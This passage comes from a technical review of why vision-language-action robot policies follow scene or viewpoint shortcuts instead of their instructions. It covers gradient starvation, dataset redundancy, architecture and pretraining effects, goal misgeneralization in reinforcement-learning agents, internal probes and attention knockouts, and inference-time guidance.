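This is a squared error, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with squared error are more robust because they don't suffer from gradient starvation. In a linearised network, squared error lets each feature, as Pezeshki and colleagues define it, develop independently of the others.

The conjecture doesn't ensure that a VLA will use the instruction, for two reasons. The theory's features are combinations of scene and goal, so learning each one independently can still leave the goal input with little influence. And a VLA that learns new features isn't linearised, so its routes may compete like the two products above, which also had a squared error. If the observation and instruction determine the action, a flow-matching network can predict the direction exactly, so its error can also fall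 to zero. VLAs that choose among discrete action tokens are closer to the original theory.

The loss also affects which examples supply the remaining gradient. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) sorted training examples by the size of their errors at five points between 5,000 and 60,000 training steps. With squared-error regression, the 10% of examples with the largest errors always supplied more than 10% of the gradient, and their share grew during training. Flow matching spread the gradient more evenly, at least for mixtures with little noise. Regression might therefore give more weight to the few episodes in which the scene route fails. But the paper did not sort examples by whether they needed the instruction, and a large error may come from a clumsy demonstration.

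### Errors that the instruction can correct

Some error always remains in real data, but not all of it trains the goal route. Suppose demonstrators make a mistake at random in 10% of episodes and do the opposite of the task. If the usual action is coded as 1 and its opposite as −1, the scene route settles on an output of 0.8 under squared error. This is 0.2 too low in 90% of episodes and 1.8 too high in the other 10%, so the average error is zero. Individual demonstrations still produce gradients, some of them large, but these cancel out for the goal weights. The same happens under cross-entropy.

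The goal route can learn only from errors that the instruction would predict. If the wallpaper is out of view in 5% of images, the scene route cannot identify the goal there, and the average signal for the goal input stays at 5% of its starting value. In the model with two products, the goal product then grows at a twentieth of its original rate and eventually replaces the scene product completely, because only the goal input fits every image. Scenes that allow two goals also provide such a signal, and the information bound that Xu and colleagues use limits how much learning from them can reduce the loss.

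A larger network could instead use the instruction only when the wallpaper is out of view. It would then fit all the data and still open the drawer when someone in kitchen A asks for the cup. So even when some signal survives, a network can learn to read its instruction without learning to follow it everywhere.

### Can a network recover later?

Experiments on critical learning periods suggest that starvation may sometimes outlast the redundancy in the data, so more varied data may not always cure it. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* cut each picture into a left and a right half and fed the halves into separate branches of a network, which merged later. The network first trained with the right half blurred, then for another 180 epochs, or passes through the data, with both halves sharp.

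After normal training, units in the last layer responded about equally to both halves. When the blur had lasted long enough, they still responded almost only to the left half after the 180 normal epochs. Accuracy also fell, but less sharply, because the left half is usually enough to recognise the picture. The damage was greater in deeper networks.

Another experiment is closer to the goal route, which has to combine two inputs. A transformer had to name the action in a video from two frames, a task where the movement between frames is important. For a limited period, the team paired frames from unrelated videos. When this period came early in training, it lowered final accuracy by up to 20%, even though the paired frames came from the same video again afterwards.

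A simpler model suggests that non-linear layers make the failure permanent. In a deep linear network, switching off one input could stop the network from learning another useful input early in training, but the network later recovered, unlike the non-linear networks. However, this analysis assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, which excludes the redundancy between scene and goal. The researchers also damaged an input on purpose in all these experiments, so the results show that a network can fail to recover from a bad start, but not that redundancy causes one.

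The strongest counterevidence comes from robots. In *APT*, Xu and colleagues tested their remedy of training on images alone before adding language. This gives the scene route the largest possible head start, so if the first route always blocked the second, the policy should have ignored its instructions. It followed them better than a policy trained on both from the beginning:

| Simulated pick-and-place test | Images and language together | Images first |
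|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 88% | 98% |
| New objects | 56% | 84% |
| New containers | 66% | 92% |
| New objects in new surroundings | 34% | 58% |

This rules out the strongest version of the starvation view, but not a weaker one. The test randomises layouts and instructions, so the scene doesn't determine the goal. If the training data vary in a similar way, a policy that uses only images still makes errors that it could correct by using the instruction. The vision-language model had also already learned to combine words and images, and it stayed frozen while the action part learned from images alone. The critical-period experiments had no such pretraining, which may be why the advice drawn from them, to train on all inputs from the start, doesn't apply here.

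### The missing measurement

A direct test would be to measure the gradient reaching a VLA's language pathway during training and check whether it shrinks as the model gets better at reading the goal from the scene. No one appears to have published such a measurement.

The nearest results measure something else. Zhang and Bisk measured sharpness, or how much the loss can rise when the weights move slightly. In a fine-tuned π0.5, the action part was about six times as sharp as the language or vision part. They suggest that the action part may be a bottleneck for the gradient, but sharpness doesn't measure how much gradient gets through. For ordinary vision-language models, *Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains* (2026) cites a finding that the average gradient for language tokens was about ten times larger than for image tokens. Starvation of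 language would suggest the opposite, but those models learn to produce text, so their loss depends on words in a way that a robot model's does not.

Xu and colleagues argue that the gradients that do reach the vision-language model damage it, because an untrained action part drifts towards visual shortcuts and makes them noisy. They infer this from how well the trained policies perform. But blocking those gradients did not clearly help by itself. Success rose from 56% to 58% with new objects but fell from 66% to 40% with new containers. π0.5 also blocks these gradients, so its action loss can starve only the action part's use of the words, not the language model itself.

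Some papers use "gradient starvation" for other problems. *OMP* (2025), a paper about robot policies, uses it to mean that squared error gives little guidance on the direction of very small movements. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses it for the case in reinforcement learning where every attempt in a group earns the same reward, so the group provides no gradient.

Measuring a small gradient in the language pathway would not by itself show that the scene route had starved it, because the gradient would be just as small if the network had already learned the goal route and fitted the data with it. In π0.5, Zhang and colleagues found a working goal route that the instruction shortcut overrides, so at least in that model the signal was strong enough for the goal route to form.

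## Do the data or the network decide which route is learned?

Suppose two laboratories train different policies on the same demonstrations from kitchens A and B. If the demonstrations determine which route a network learns, both robots should open the drawer when someone in kitchen A asks for the cup. One robot may open the drawer while the other picks up the cup if the route depends on the network instead. "The network" here means everything a laboratory can change while keeping the robot data fixed: the architecture, pretrained weights, training method and random seed (a number that sets the initial weights and the order of the examples).

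The non-identifiability argument predicts neither outcome, so we need experiments that change the data or the network and hold the other constant.

### Different policies, same mistake

Xing and colleagues tested three generalist policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. They used SIMPLER, a simulator with realistic copies of two parts of that collection, Bridge and RT-1. When told to "put the spoon on the towel", a task from Bridge, all three consistently picked up a Coke instead, a task found only in RT-1. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that in all six VLA architectures it tested, the images also influenced the actions more than the instruction did, and the instruction mattered only when the scene was ambiguous.

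This is what we would expect if the data determine which route is learned. But most VLAs are also transformers with pretrained image encoders, so a bias common to such networks could produce the same mistake.

### How a collection of small datasets ties tasks to viewpoints

Xing and colleagues trace the mistake to the way people assemble large robot datasets. They combine sub-datasets from different laboratories, each of which records a few tasks in a few scenes. Open X-Embodiment contains 182,158 distinct tasks, but only 165 of them occur in more than one sub-dataset. Scene and task can also be correlated within a sub-dataset. In one from Berkeley, people moved around behind the robot during recording, so the background changed at the same times as the task.

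Two propositions formalise this. Let *u* stand for the factors that matter to the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, and *v* for those that don't, such as the viewpoint. Xing and colleagues assume two sub-datasets of equal size, with *u* and *v* independent inside each. They measure the link between *u* and *v* over the whole collection by the normalised mutual information:

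Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

This is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Proposition 3.1 covers sub-datasets that have no task and no viewpoint in common. In that case

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C, the diversity, is the sum of the entropies of *u* and *v* within the two sub-datasets, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C = 0 and Ī = 1. With five equally common tasks in each and still one viewpoint, C = 2 × 2.32 = 4.64 and Ī falls to 0.46.

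The formula is correct, but a lower score doesn't always mean that the instruction has become more useful. Five viewpoints and one task in each sub-dataset also give 0.46. When each viewpoint has five tasks, identifying the task takes 2.32 bits beyond the viewpoint, but when each task has five viewpoints, the viewpoint alone identifies the task, so the instruction is as redundant as before.

Proposition 3.2 allows the sub-datasets to overlap. It adds up how often each one uses tasks and viewpoints that also occur in the other, which gives a number K between 0 and 4, and states that

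Ī(u, v) ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K)

Complete overlap between sub-datasets does not always remove the link between task and viewpoint, although the proposition's limit falls as overlap increases and reaches zero when overlap is complete (K = 4). Suppose two laboratories both record the drawer task and the cup task, and both use a left and a right camera. The first records the drawer in 90% of its episodes and uses the left camera in 90%, independently of the task. The second records the drawer in 10% and uses the left camera in 10%, also independently. The overlap is complete, so the proposition gives Ī = 0. The true value is 0.32, because a left-camera image probably comes from the first laboratory and therefore probably shows the drawer task. For two equal-sized sub-datasets, the link disappears only if both use the tasks in the same proportions or both use the viewpoints in the same proportions.

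### Changing the data and keeping the network

Xing and colleagues then varied diversity and overlap in LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot puts a bowl on a plate and the tasks differ in where the bowl starts. They built two sub-datasets, each pairing its own range of camera angles with its own set of bowl positions, and recorded 200 demonstrations per task. In the crossed test, they combined bowl positions from one sub-dataset with camera angles from the other. Human raters watched each trial and scored it 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous case and 0 for an attempt at the right task.

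They tested three policies: MiniVLA, a VLA with under a billion parameters; π0; and Diffusion Policy, which receives no language. Widening the range of camera angles within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced shortcuts in all three. Each policy went from relying completely on the viewpoint and never succeeding to succeeding at least some of the time. The shortcut disappeared before the policy could do the task reliably. More bowl positions per sub-dataset also helped the two VLAs, but not Diffusion Policy.

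More variety can also make things worse. In another experiment, MiniVLA learned ten tasks from either two viewpoints or ten. With ten, each task had its own viewpoint, so the viewpoint alone identified the task, and success in the crossed test fell to zero.

These experiments are strong evidence that the data matter. They are weaker evidence about instructions, because the team removed the second bowl from the LIBERO scenes and the image alone now shows where to reach. A policy that fails therefore ignores the visible bowl as well as the instruction.

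A test with a real arm avoids this problem. A tissue bag and a snack bag both lay on the table. Xing and colleagues trained π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving the tissue bag, all filmed from the left camera, and 20 of moving the snack bag, all filmed from the right. When they swapped the cameras, π0 had a shortcut score of 0.6 and succeeded in 20% of trials. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, and the shortcut score fell to 0 while success rose to 75%. Generating artificial images of each demonstration from the other camera gave a shortcut score of 0.15 and a success rate of 55%.

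The third object is the most informative part of this experiment, because the new demonstrations still never show the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. A small additive model shows how they can help anyway. Let the action be

a = w_camera · v + w_object

where *v* is +1 for the left camera and −1 for the right, and each object has its own w_object. The correct action is +1 for the tissue bag, −1 for the snack bag and 0 for the third object. Since the third object requires 0 from both cameras, w_camera must be 0, and the other weights follow. The data now determine what this model does in the crossed test.

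A larger network could learn to ignore the camera for the third object only, which would fit every demonstration but fail the crossed test. π0 mostly didn't do this. So whether a dataset determines the effect of the instruction depends partly on which functions the network can represent or tends to learn.

The camera-angle results also depend on the network. As long as the two ranges don't overlap, the angle identifies the sub-dataset perfectly, however wide or close the ranges are. The policies still improved, presumably because they respond similarly to similar angles and because a smaller gap makes the cue weaker. Xing and colleagues chose different camera settings for each policy to find the point where its behaviour changed, so we can't use their results to rank the policies. They list a comparison of architectures as future work.

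### Changing the network and keeping the data

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They used the same kind of setup, with two LIBERO-Spatial tasks that each have their own viewpoint, and trained a range of VLAs on the same demonstrations. They counted an episode as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl location. Several of the policies are variants of SmolVLA, a small open VLA. SmolVLA-VLM keeps its pretrained vision-language model, or backbone, but starts the action part from random weights. SmolVLA-V1 uses an earlier version of the backbone.

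The table below gives averages over three seeds, in percent, for the largest difference in viewpoint. The first three result columns cover the crossed test, and the "neither" column is 100 minus the other two.

| Policy | Follows the viewpoint | Completes the instructed task | Neither | Success on familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 | 10 | 90 | 62 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 17 | 4 | 79 | 34 |
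| SmolVLA-V1 | 45 | 4 | 51 | 37 |
| MiniVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| π0 | 99 | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66 |

Models trained on the same demonstrations took the shortcut at rates from 0% to 100%, so the data alone do not decide which route is learned. A model can avoid the shortcut and still fail to follow the instruction. SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint, but it completed the instructed task in only a tenth of crossed episodes. The weaker variants failed about two thirds of the time even on familiar pairings, so some of their low shortcut rates may reflect poor task execution.

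A second simulated task reduces this concern. The robot had to place a cube on the left or right mat, and the background color, brown or white, indicated which one. All five policies tested on this task succeeded in at least 90% of familiar episodes. In the crossed test, SmolVLA-VLM, SmolVLA-V1, π0 and π0.5 always followed the background. SmolVLA again never did, but it completed the instructed task only 5% of the time.

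Gerigk and colleagues conclude that neither the size of the backbone nor its general performance predicts shortcuts. MiniVLA is much smaller than π0 and just as prone to them, while SmolVLA, also small, avoids them. They also built SmolVLA variants with two other backbones, Qwen2.5-VL and PaliGemma. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average benchmark scores of the backbones they tried, but its variant had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate. The variant with PaliGemma, which π0 also uses, had the highest shortcut rate. This suggests that some of the tendency comes from the backbone, although they tested too few backbones to rule out a moderate link with size.

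The evidence for the backbone's effect is also noisy. SmolVLA-VLM and SmolVLA-V1 differ mainly in their backbones and have average shortcut rates of 17% and 45%, but the standard deviations across seeds are 28 and 26 points. With only three seeds, SmolVLA-VLM's average and standard deviation mean that one seed produced nearly all the shortcuts, taking them in about half of its crossed episodes. Gerigk and colleagues describe this variant as free of shortcuts, but that is true of at most two of the three seeds.

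### What action pretraining adds

The clearest contrast is between SmolVLA and SmolVLA-VLM. They share a backbone, but only SmolVLA's action part was pretrained on other robot data. This pretraining lowered the shortcut rate on the cube task from 100% to 0%, with no variation between seeds. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that pretraining on many different tasks teaches a network to use language.

Xu and colleagues, who first train the action part of their policy without language, also report better results on changed instructions. One test in the LIBERO-PRO benchmark replaces the object named in the instruction with another object in the same scene. π0 never succeeded on this test, and π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time in any part of the benchmark. Their policy succeeded between 12% and 62% of the time. It also has a different backbone from π0 and π0.5, so the pick-and-place comparison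 described earlier better isolates the effect of pretraining.

Action pretraining doesn't guarantee that a policy will follow instructions, since π0 and π0.5 had it too and took the shortcut almost every time. It also makes the effects of the data and the network harder to separate, because what counts as a property of the network when we train it on the two kitchens may come from data it saw earlier.

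### Measuring the pull of the cue inside the network

To see how the networks differ internally, Gerigk and colleagues looked at the action tokens, the part of a VLA's internal state from which it computes the motion. They recorded the average state *h* for each familiar pairing of instruction and viewpoint. In a crossed test, one of these averages, c_task, shares the instruction, and the other, c_cue, shares the viewpoint. The action margin compares the distances to the two:

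m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

A margin of +1 means the network's state matches its state when the viewpoint's usual task is also the instructed one. A margin of −1 means it matches the state for the instructed task, and 0 means it is equally far from both.

Across 21 combinations of seven policies and three viewpoint differences, Kendall's tau between action margin and shortcut rate was 0.83. Kendall's tau measures how often two rankings put pairs in the same order, and 1 is perfect agreement. Computing the margin requires only the first image of each episode, so it can identify a policy prone to shortcuts without running the robot. However, the 21 combinations are not independent, since each policy appears three times.

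The team then used attention knockouts to find where the cue enters. They blocked the action tokens from attending to one source, such as the image or the instruction, at one layer at a time, and measured how the margin changed. For example, if the margin falls from 0.4 to −0.1 when they block the image, the image was pushing the network towards the viewpoint's task.

In all three policies examined (π0, SmolVLA-V1 and SmolVLA), the image pushed the action tokens towards the cue in early layers. Later, the instruction pulled them back towards the requested task in SmolVLA, but this correction was weak or went the wrong way in the policies prone to shortcuts. The separation between image and instruction effects may be imperfect, because a vision-language model mixes image and word features, so the word tokens in later layers can also carry visual information.

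Gerigk and colleagues also tracked a "language share", which differs from the measure of the same name described earlier. It compares how far the action tokens move along the line between the two tasks when only the instruction changes (S_L) and when only the viewpoint changes (S_V):

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

Action pretraining gave both SmolVLA and π0 a higher language share at the start of training. The share then rose too little or fell during ordinary training on the redundant demonstrations. This fits the earlier model with two weights on each route, in which a goal route that starts stronger keeps some of its advantage.

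### Agents with no goal input

The effects of pretraining and architecture are hard to separate in robot policies, and few teams have the compute to train more than three seeds. Smaller agents without a goal input avoid both problems, but they can still learn to rely on either of two features that coincide in training, such as the position of a reward and the object that provides it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. They argue that this failure requires a proxy that matches the true goal in training, but that such a proxy is not enough to cause it. Whether the failure occurs then depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training method, meaning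 their built-in preferences among solutions that fit the training data.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the true goal, either because the proxies use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In a maze game where keys open chests and only opening chests earns a reward, they trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This fits the frequent-feedback explanation, but they did not measure how easily an agent learns each goal separately.

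Their results support both answers. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, so a small change in the data can be enough to change which route is learned. But two parts of the same agent learned different proxies from the same episodes. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest value to standing at the wall where the coin usually was. The actor, which chooses the moves, kept going right. When the team made the wall permeable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

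Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with different seeds learned the same proxies. In a maze where the reward had always been a yellow line, the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It seemed to systematically prefer colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment with 100 seeds in a simpler maze. Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line, though others still chose the gem. The agents appear to differ because they receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would go to a green line, while one that used the red channel would go to the gem.

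On a black background, where the yellow line is equally bright in both channels, agents choosing between a red and a green line split about evenly, so the seed alone decided which channel most of them used. On the original patterned backgrounds, more agents behaved as if they relied on green than on red, perhaps because the patterns' colours are unevenly spread across the channels. Agents may therefore choose systematically among tied features when one is easier to use, and arbitrarily when none is. An agent's preference between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and a red line, so the colour channel only partly accounts for that second preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, also split evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

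They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, and none of the other 511 did. An experiment with only three seeds would almost certainly miss such an agent.

The seed in these experiments sets both the initial weights and the training mazes. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, varied initial weights and data order separately. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using one dataset that fits two rules. A string is valid under the first rule if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second rule also requires the brackets to be properly nested. They varied the number of layers and attention heads and the weight decay, and trained every combination with five sets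 of initial weights and three data orders.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting, most followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule fairly consistently. One-layer networks never learned nesting, while two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. Weight decay moved two-layer networks towards nesting but one- and three-layer networks towards counting. If weight decay favours simple solutions, then which rule is simpler depends on the architecture.

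On the unfamiliar strings, some one-layer networks instead checked only whether the first bracket was an opening one, a rule that would have failed on many of the training strings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A network's behaviour in a crossed test therefore need not match any rule that fits its training data.

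### Why the answers don't compete

Redundancy in the data makes the failure possible, and the network determines whether it happens and what form it takes. Each group of experiments changed either the data or the network and kept the other fixed, so both groups can find a large effect. With enough crossed examples, networks that fit the demonstrations well should agree more closely. When such examples are as rare as in Fang and colleagues' experiment with three white cups, the network probably still strongly influences whether they are enough.

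This doesn't mean that we can assign a fixed share of the blame to each. Gerigk and colleagues also trained SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 on a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on a left or right target. In one dataset only the cup's colour revealed the target, and in the other a blue towel in the background did so as well. Their shortcut rates in the crossed test were:

| Policy | Colour only | Colour and background |
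|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 27.5% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 17.5% | 100% |

Adding a towel as a background cue raised the shortcut rate by 27.5 points in one network and 82.5 in the other. Changing the network raised it by 17.5 points on one dataset and 72.5 on the other. Each effect's size depended on the other factor, although each figure comes from a single trained network and 40 crossed trials. The colour already revealed the target in every demonstration, so the towel added another, probably stronger, cue without making the stated goal any more redundant.

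### Separating architecture, pretraining and seed

No published comparison of VLAs fully separates the effect of the data from that of the network. Replacing one ready-made backbone with another changes both the architecture and the pretraining data. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) comes close to isolating pretraining by changing only the backbone's weights and keeping the action part, the robot data and the training budget the same. This change improved ordinary success by 7.6 to 21.4 points, but a policy can succeed more often without relying more on its instructions.

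A suitable experiment would pretrain two architectures on the same data, each with and without a stage of varied robot tasks, then fine-tune all four networks on the same redundant demonstrations. Repeating the fine-tuning with a few percent of crossed episodes would show whether the differences between networks shrink once the data determine the goal. The initial weights and the order of the examples should vary separately, as in the bracket experiment.

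Besides the crossed test, each policy would need a test of the instructed task in a neutral scene. Otherwise, a policy that performs tasks poorly could appear not to use the shortcut.

Three seeds per condition would be too few. If a third of training runs end in the shortcut, there is a 30% chance that none of three runs will, but only about a 2% chance with ten. Training each of the four networks ten times with crossed episodes and ten times without takes 80 runs. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 in eight hours on four GPUs, so 80 such runs would take roughly 2,600 GPU-hours, not counting the pretraining.

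## Is the goal route never learned, or learned and overruled?

A crossed test shows which source a robot followed, but not what else its network contains. A robot that opens the drawer when someone asks for the cup may have no goal route, meaning no computation that finds the cup from its name and moves the arm there. Or it may have a working goal route that a stronger scene route or instruction shortcut outweighs. The strong form of the gradient starvation view predicts the first, because a route that received almost no training signal should hardly exist. The starvation theorem is a more limited claim, that a stronger feature reduces the network's response to a weaker one.

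If the goal route does exist, it should be possible to strengthen it without retraining the network.

### Decoding the goal is not the same as using it

*Encoded but Not in Control* used linear probes to look for the goal in the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It paired each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six requests, one for the scene's usual target and five for other objects in view. From the average activity at the words of the instruction, the probes almost always identified the requested object correctly, both before and after the policies were fine-tuned. But when the request changed, π0.5 approached the new object in 13.0% of trials and the old target in 86.5%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 1.3% and 96.5%.

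The probes don't show that the network causally uses the goal, as the paper itself says. They read the activity at the instruction's own words, so they can succeed if the network merely passes the word "ketchup" along. In the two-weight model with w_scene = 1 and w_goal = 0, a probe can read *g* perfectly from the input, but *g* has no effect on the output. The probes also don't show that the network has located the ketchup in the image, which the goal route requires.

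The paper also decoded a provisional action from each layer of four policies, using one successful episode per policy. Changing the instruction changed these actions, so the words do affect the part of the network that produces the motion. But random sentences generally changed them more than requests for another visible object did, so a large change doesn't mean the action moved towards the new target.

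The same gap between information and action appears outside robotics. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which an agent correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway.

A stronger test changes the internal activity and measures what happens to the action. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* tests its probes for action information by removing the component of the activity that a probe reads. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses interchange interventions, which copy part of the activity from one run into another. Suppose the instruction names the cup in one run and the can in the other. If copying activity from the can run into the cup run sends the arm to the can, that activity helps to select the target. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the results, copying the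 activity at π0.5's image patches can redirect the arm to the other object. Later word positions also contain information about the target's location.

### Moving the object and changing the request

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a goal route exists. They tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In the demonstrations, each requested object stands at one of two fixed positions, which they call its training place.

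The first test swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. Five of the six policies almost always went to the requested object's position from training, although a different object was now there. This result can't distinguish between the two shortcuts, because the scene's usual destination and the requested object's training position are the same place.

The second test kept the scene the same but requested a different object in it. The team chose scenes where the scene's usual destination, the new object's position in training and its current position were all different. The table shows the percentage of first closes at each position, from 100 or 200 episodes per policy and test.

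| Policy | Object moved: training place | Object moved: object itself | New request: scene's usual place | New request: new object's training place | New request: new object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

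OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mainly use the scene route. The three π models respond to the new instruction, but mostly go to where the requested object stood in training. Only π0.5 reaches a moved object at all. In Gerigk and colleagues' experiments, however, SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint or the background, so a policy that does not follow one scene cue may still follow another.

The 78.5% for π0.5 appears to conflict with *Encoded but Not in Control*, where the same model mostly approached the scene's old target. The choice of scenes may explain part of the difference. If the old target is where the new object was during training, both shortcuts lead to the old target. Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases from this test.

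The instruction shortcut may also explain why π0.5 followed the new request in Li and colleagues' soup scene but almost never did in their salad dressing scene. The shortcut would produce this difference if the salad dressing was at its training place in the soup scene, but the soup was not at its training place in the salad dressing scene. A broader test by Zhang and colleagues seems to include a similar case. When asked for soup in the cream cheese scene, π0 and π0-FAST reached it every time, but neither reached the requested object in any of the other nine scenes. The soup was presumably at its training place in the cream cheese scene, so success on a new request doesn't always show that a policy has a goal route.

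### Does the name still find the object?

Zhang and colleagues measured attention to see whether the policies could still locate a moved object. Attention weights determine how much each word or image patch draws on the others. They compared the attention from an object's name to the patches showing that object with the name's average attention over the whole image.

In π0.5, attention from an object's name followed the object when it moved. Moving a wine bottle raised the share of the name's attention on the bottle's new position from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, the name's attention to its own object was 6.4 times the image average, compared with 1.3 times when the instruction named a different object. In π0, attention to the named object was only 0.79 times the average. In OpenVLA-OFT, it was 1.50 times the average with the right name and 1.43 times with a wrong one, so the name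 made almost no difference.

π0.5's attention also followed a new request in an unchanged scene. It was 4.5 times the image average on the requested object, 2.3 times on whatever stood where that object had been in training, and average at the scene's usual destination. Yet the gripper first closed on the requested object in only 1% of these episodes.

*Encoded but Not in Control* shows a counterexample in which the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce but π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce. This may not be typical of the model. Zhang and colleagues examined five objects under their own and other names, and BBQ sauce was the only one whose own name consistently failed to draw the most attention to it.

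Attention is still only a measure of where information could flow. π0.5 could locate the bottle without using its location to move the arm.

### Cutting one path at a time

The instruction can reach the part of π0.5 that produces actions through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, the image patches first take in information from the instruction, and the action part then reads those patches. In the direct pathway, the action part reads the words of the instruction. Zhang and colleagues blocked one pathway at a time by setting its attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the images or the instruction.

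If π0.5 locates the object but doesn't use the result, cutting the grounding pathway should make no difference. If the goal route works but something on the direct pathway outweighs it, cutting the direct pathway should increase reaches to moved objects. The table gives counts out of 200 episodes with moved objects.

| Pathway cut in π0.5 | First closes on moved object | First closes at training place | Completes task |
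|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column excludes reaches in two tasks where the moved object stood at the other training place, because a habit could also move the arm there. When those reaches are included, the direct cut raises the total from 43 to 104.

So π0.5 does have a goal route, and it already guides some actions. The last row helps rule out the possibility that the direct cut merely makes the arm wander until it happens to find the object. If it did, most of the extra reaches should remain when the grounding pathway is also cut, but reaches fall to 4. π0.5 also keeps its ordinary skill after the direct cut, still reaching the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes.

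When both pathways were cut, so that the action part received no instruction, the gripper closed at the object's training place in 86 episodes and at the other training place in 74. This nearly even split suggests that the arm often goes to one of these two places by default, and that the instruction normally helps select which one.

To see what the direct pathway carries, the team gave the action part one instruction and the image patches another. In an orange juice scene, the patches received the correct instruction and the action part received one for a second object. The gripper then closed at the second object's training place in 16 of 50 episodes, but never did so when the action part received the correct instruction or none. The effect differed in a soup scene, where the scene's own instruction drew the arm to a place learned in training.

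The same cuts had a different result in π0. Its gripper closed at the training place in 197 of 200 episodes with no cut and in 198 with the direct pathway cut. Neither cut produced a reach that Zhang and colleagues could attribute to grounding, so if π0 has a goal route, these cuts did not reveal it. Changing the object's name also altered the patches showing the named objects less than the rest of the image in π0, but more than the rest in π0.5.

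The experiment provides limited evidence about scene cues because, in π0.5, the shortcut that outweighs the goal route also uses the instruction. Zhang and colleagues did not cut the pathways of the three policies that follow the scene, and they tested the cuts with moved objects rather than with new requests in familiar scenes.

### Steering a frozen policy

Inference-time guidance provides further evidence because it changes how a policy computes its actions without changing its weights. Amplifying the effect of the goal route should help if the route exists but is too weak, and should fail if there is no route to amplify.

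Fang and colleagues call their method Counterfactual Action Guidance. At each step, it computes one planned motion with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a_guided = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy, and a larger ω gives the instruction more influence. The plan without an instruction comes either from the same policy with its language input removed or from a separate network trained without language. Each cell in the table below lists LIBERO-CF results, in percent, for the ordinary policy, guidance with the same network, and guidance with the separate network, in that order.

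| Policy | Touches named object | Completes new task | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 / 5.8 / 11.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 2.1 | 78.6 / 76.3 / 41.0 |
| π0 | 28.8 / 31.9 / 37.3 | 9.6 / 9.6 / 10.4 | 45.0 / 27.6 / 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 / 40.5 / 46.3 | 13.2 / 16.8 / 21.7 | 60.9 / 43.5 / 36.2 |

π0.5 improves the most. With the separate network, OpenVLA-OFT completes the old task about half as often but hardly ever completes the new one. Guidance has weakened its scene route without uncovering much of a goal route, which is what strong starvation would predict, although a lack of skill at the new tasks would look similar. In real-robot tests with the separate network, contact with the named object rose by 9.4% on average and task success by 17.2%.

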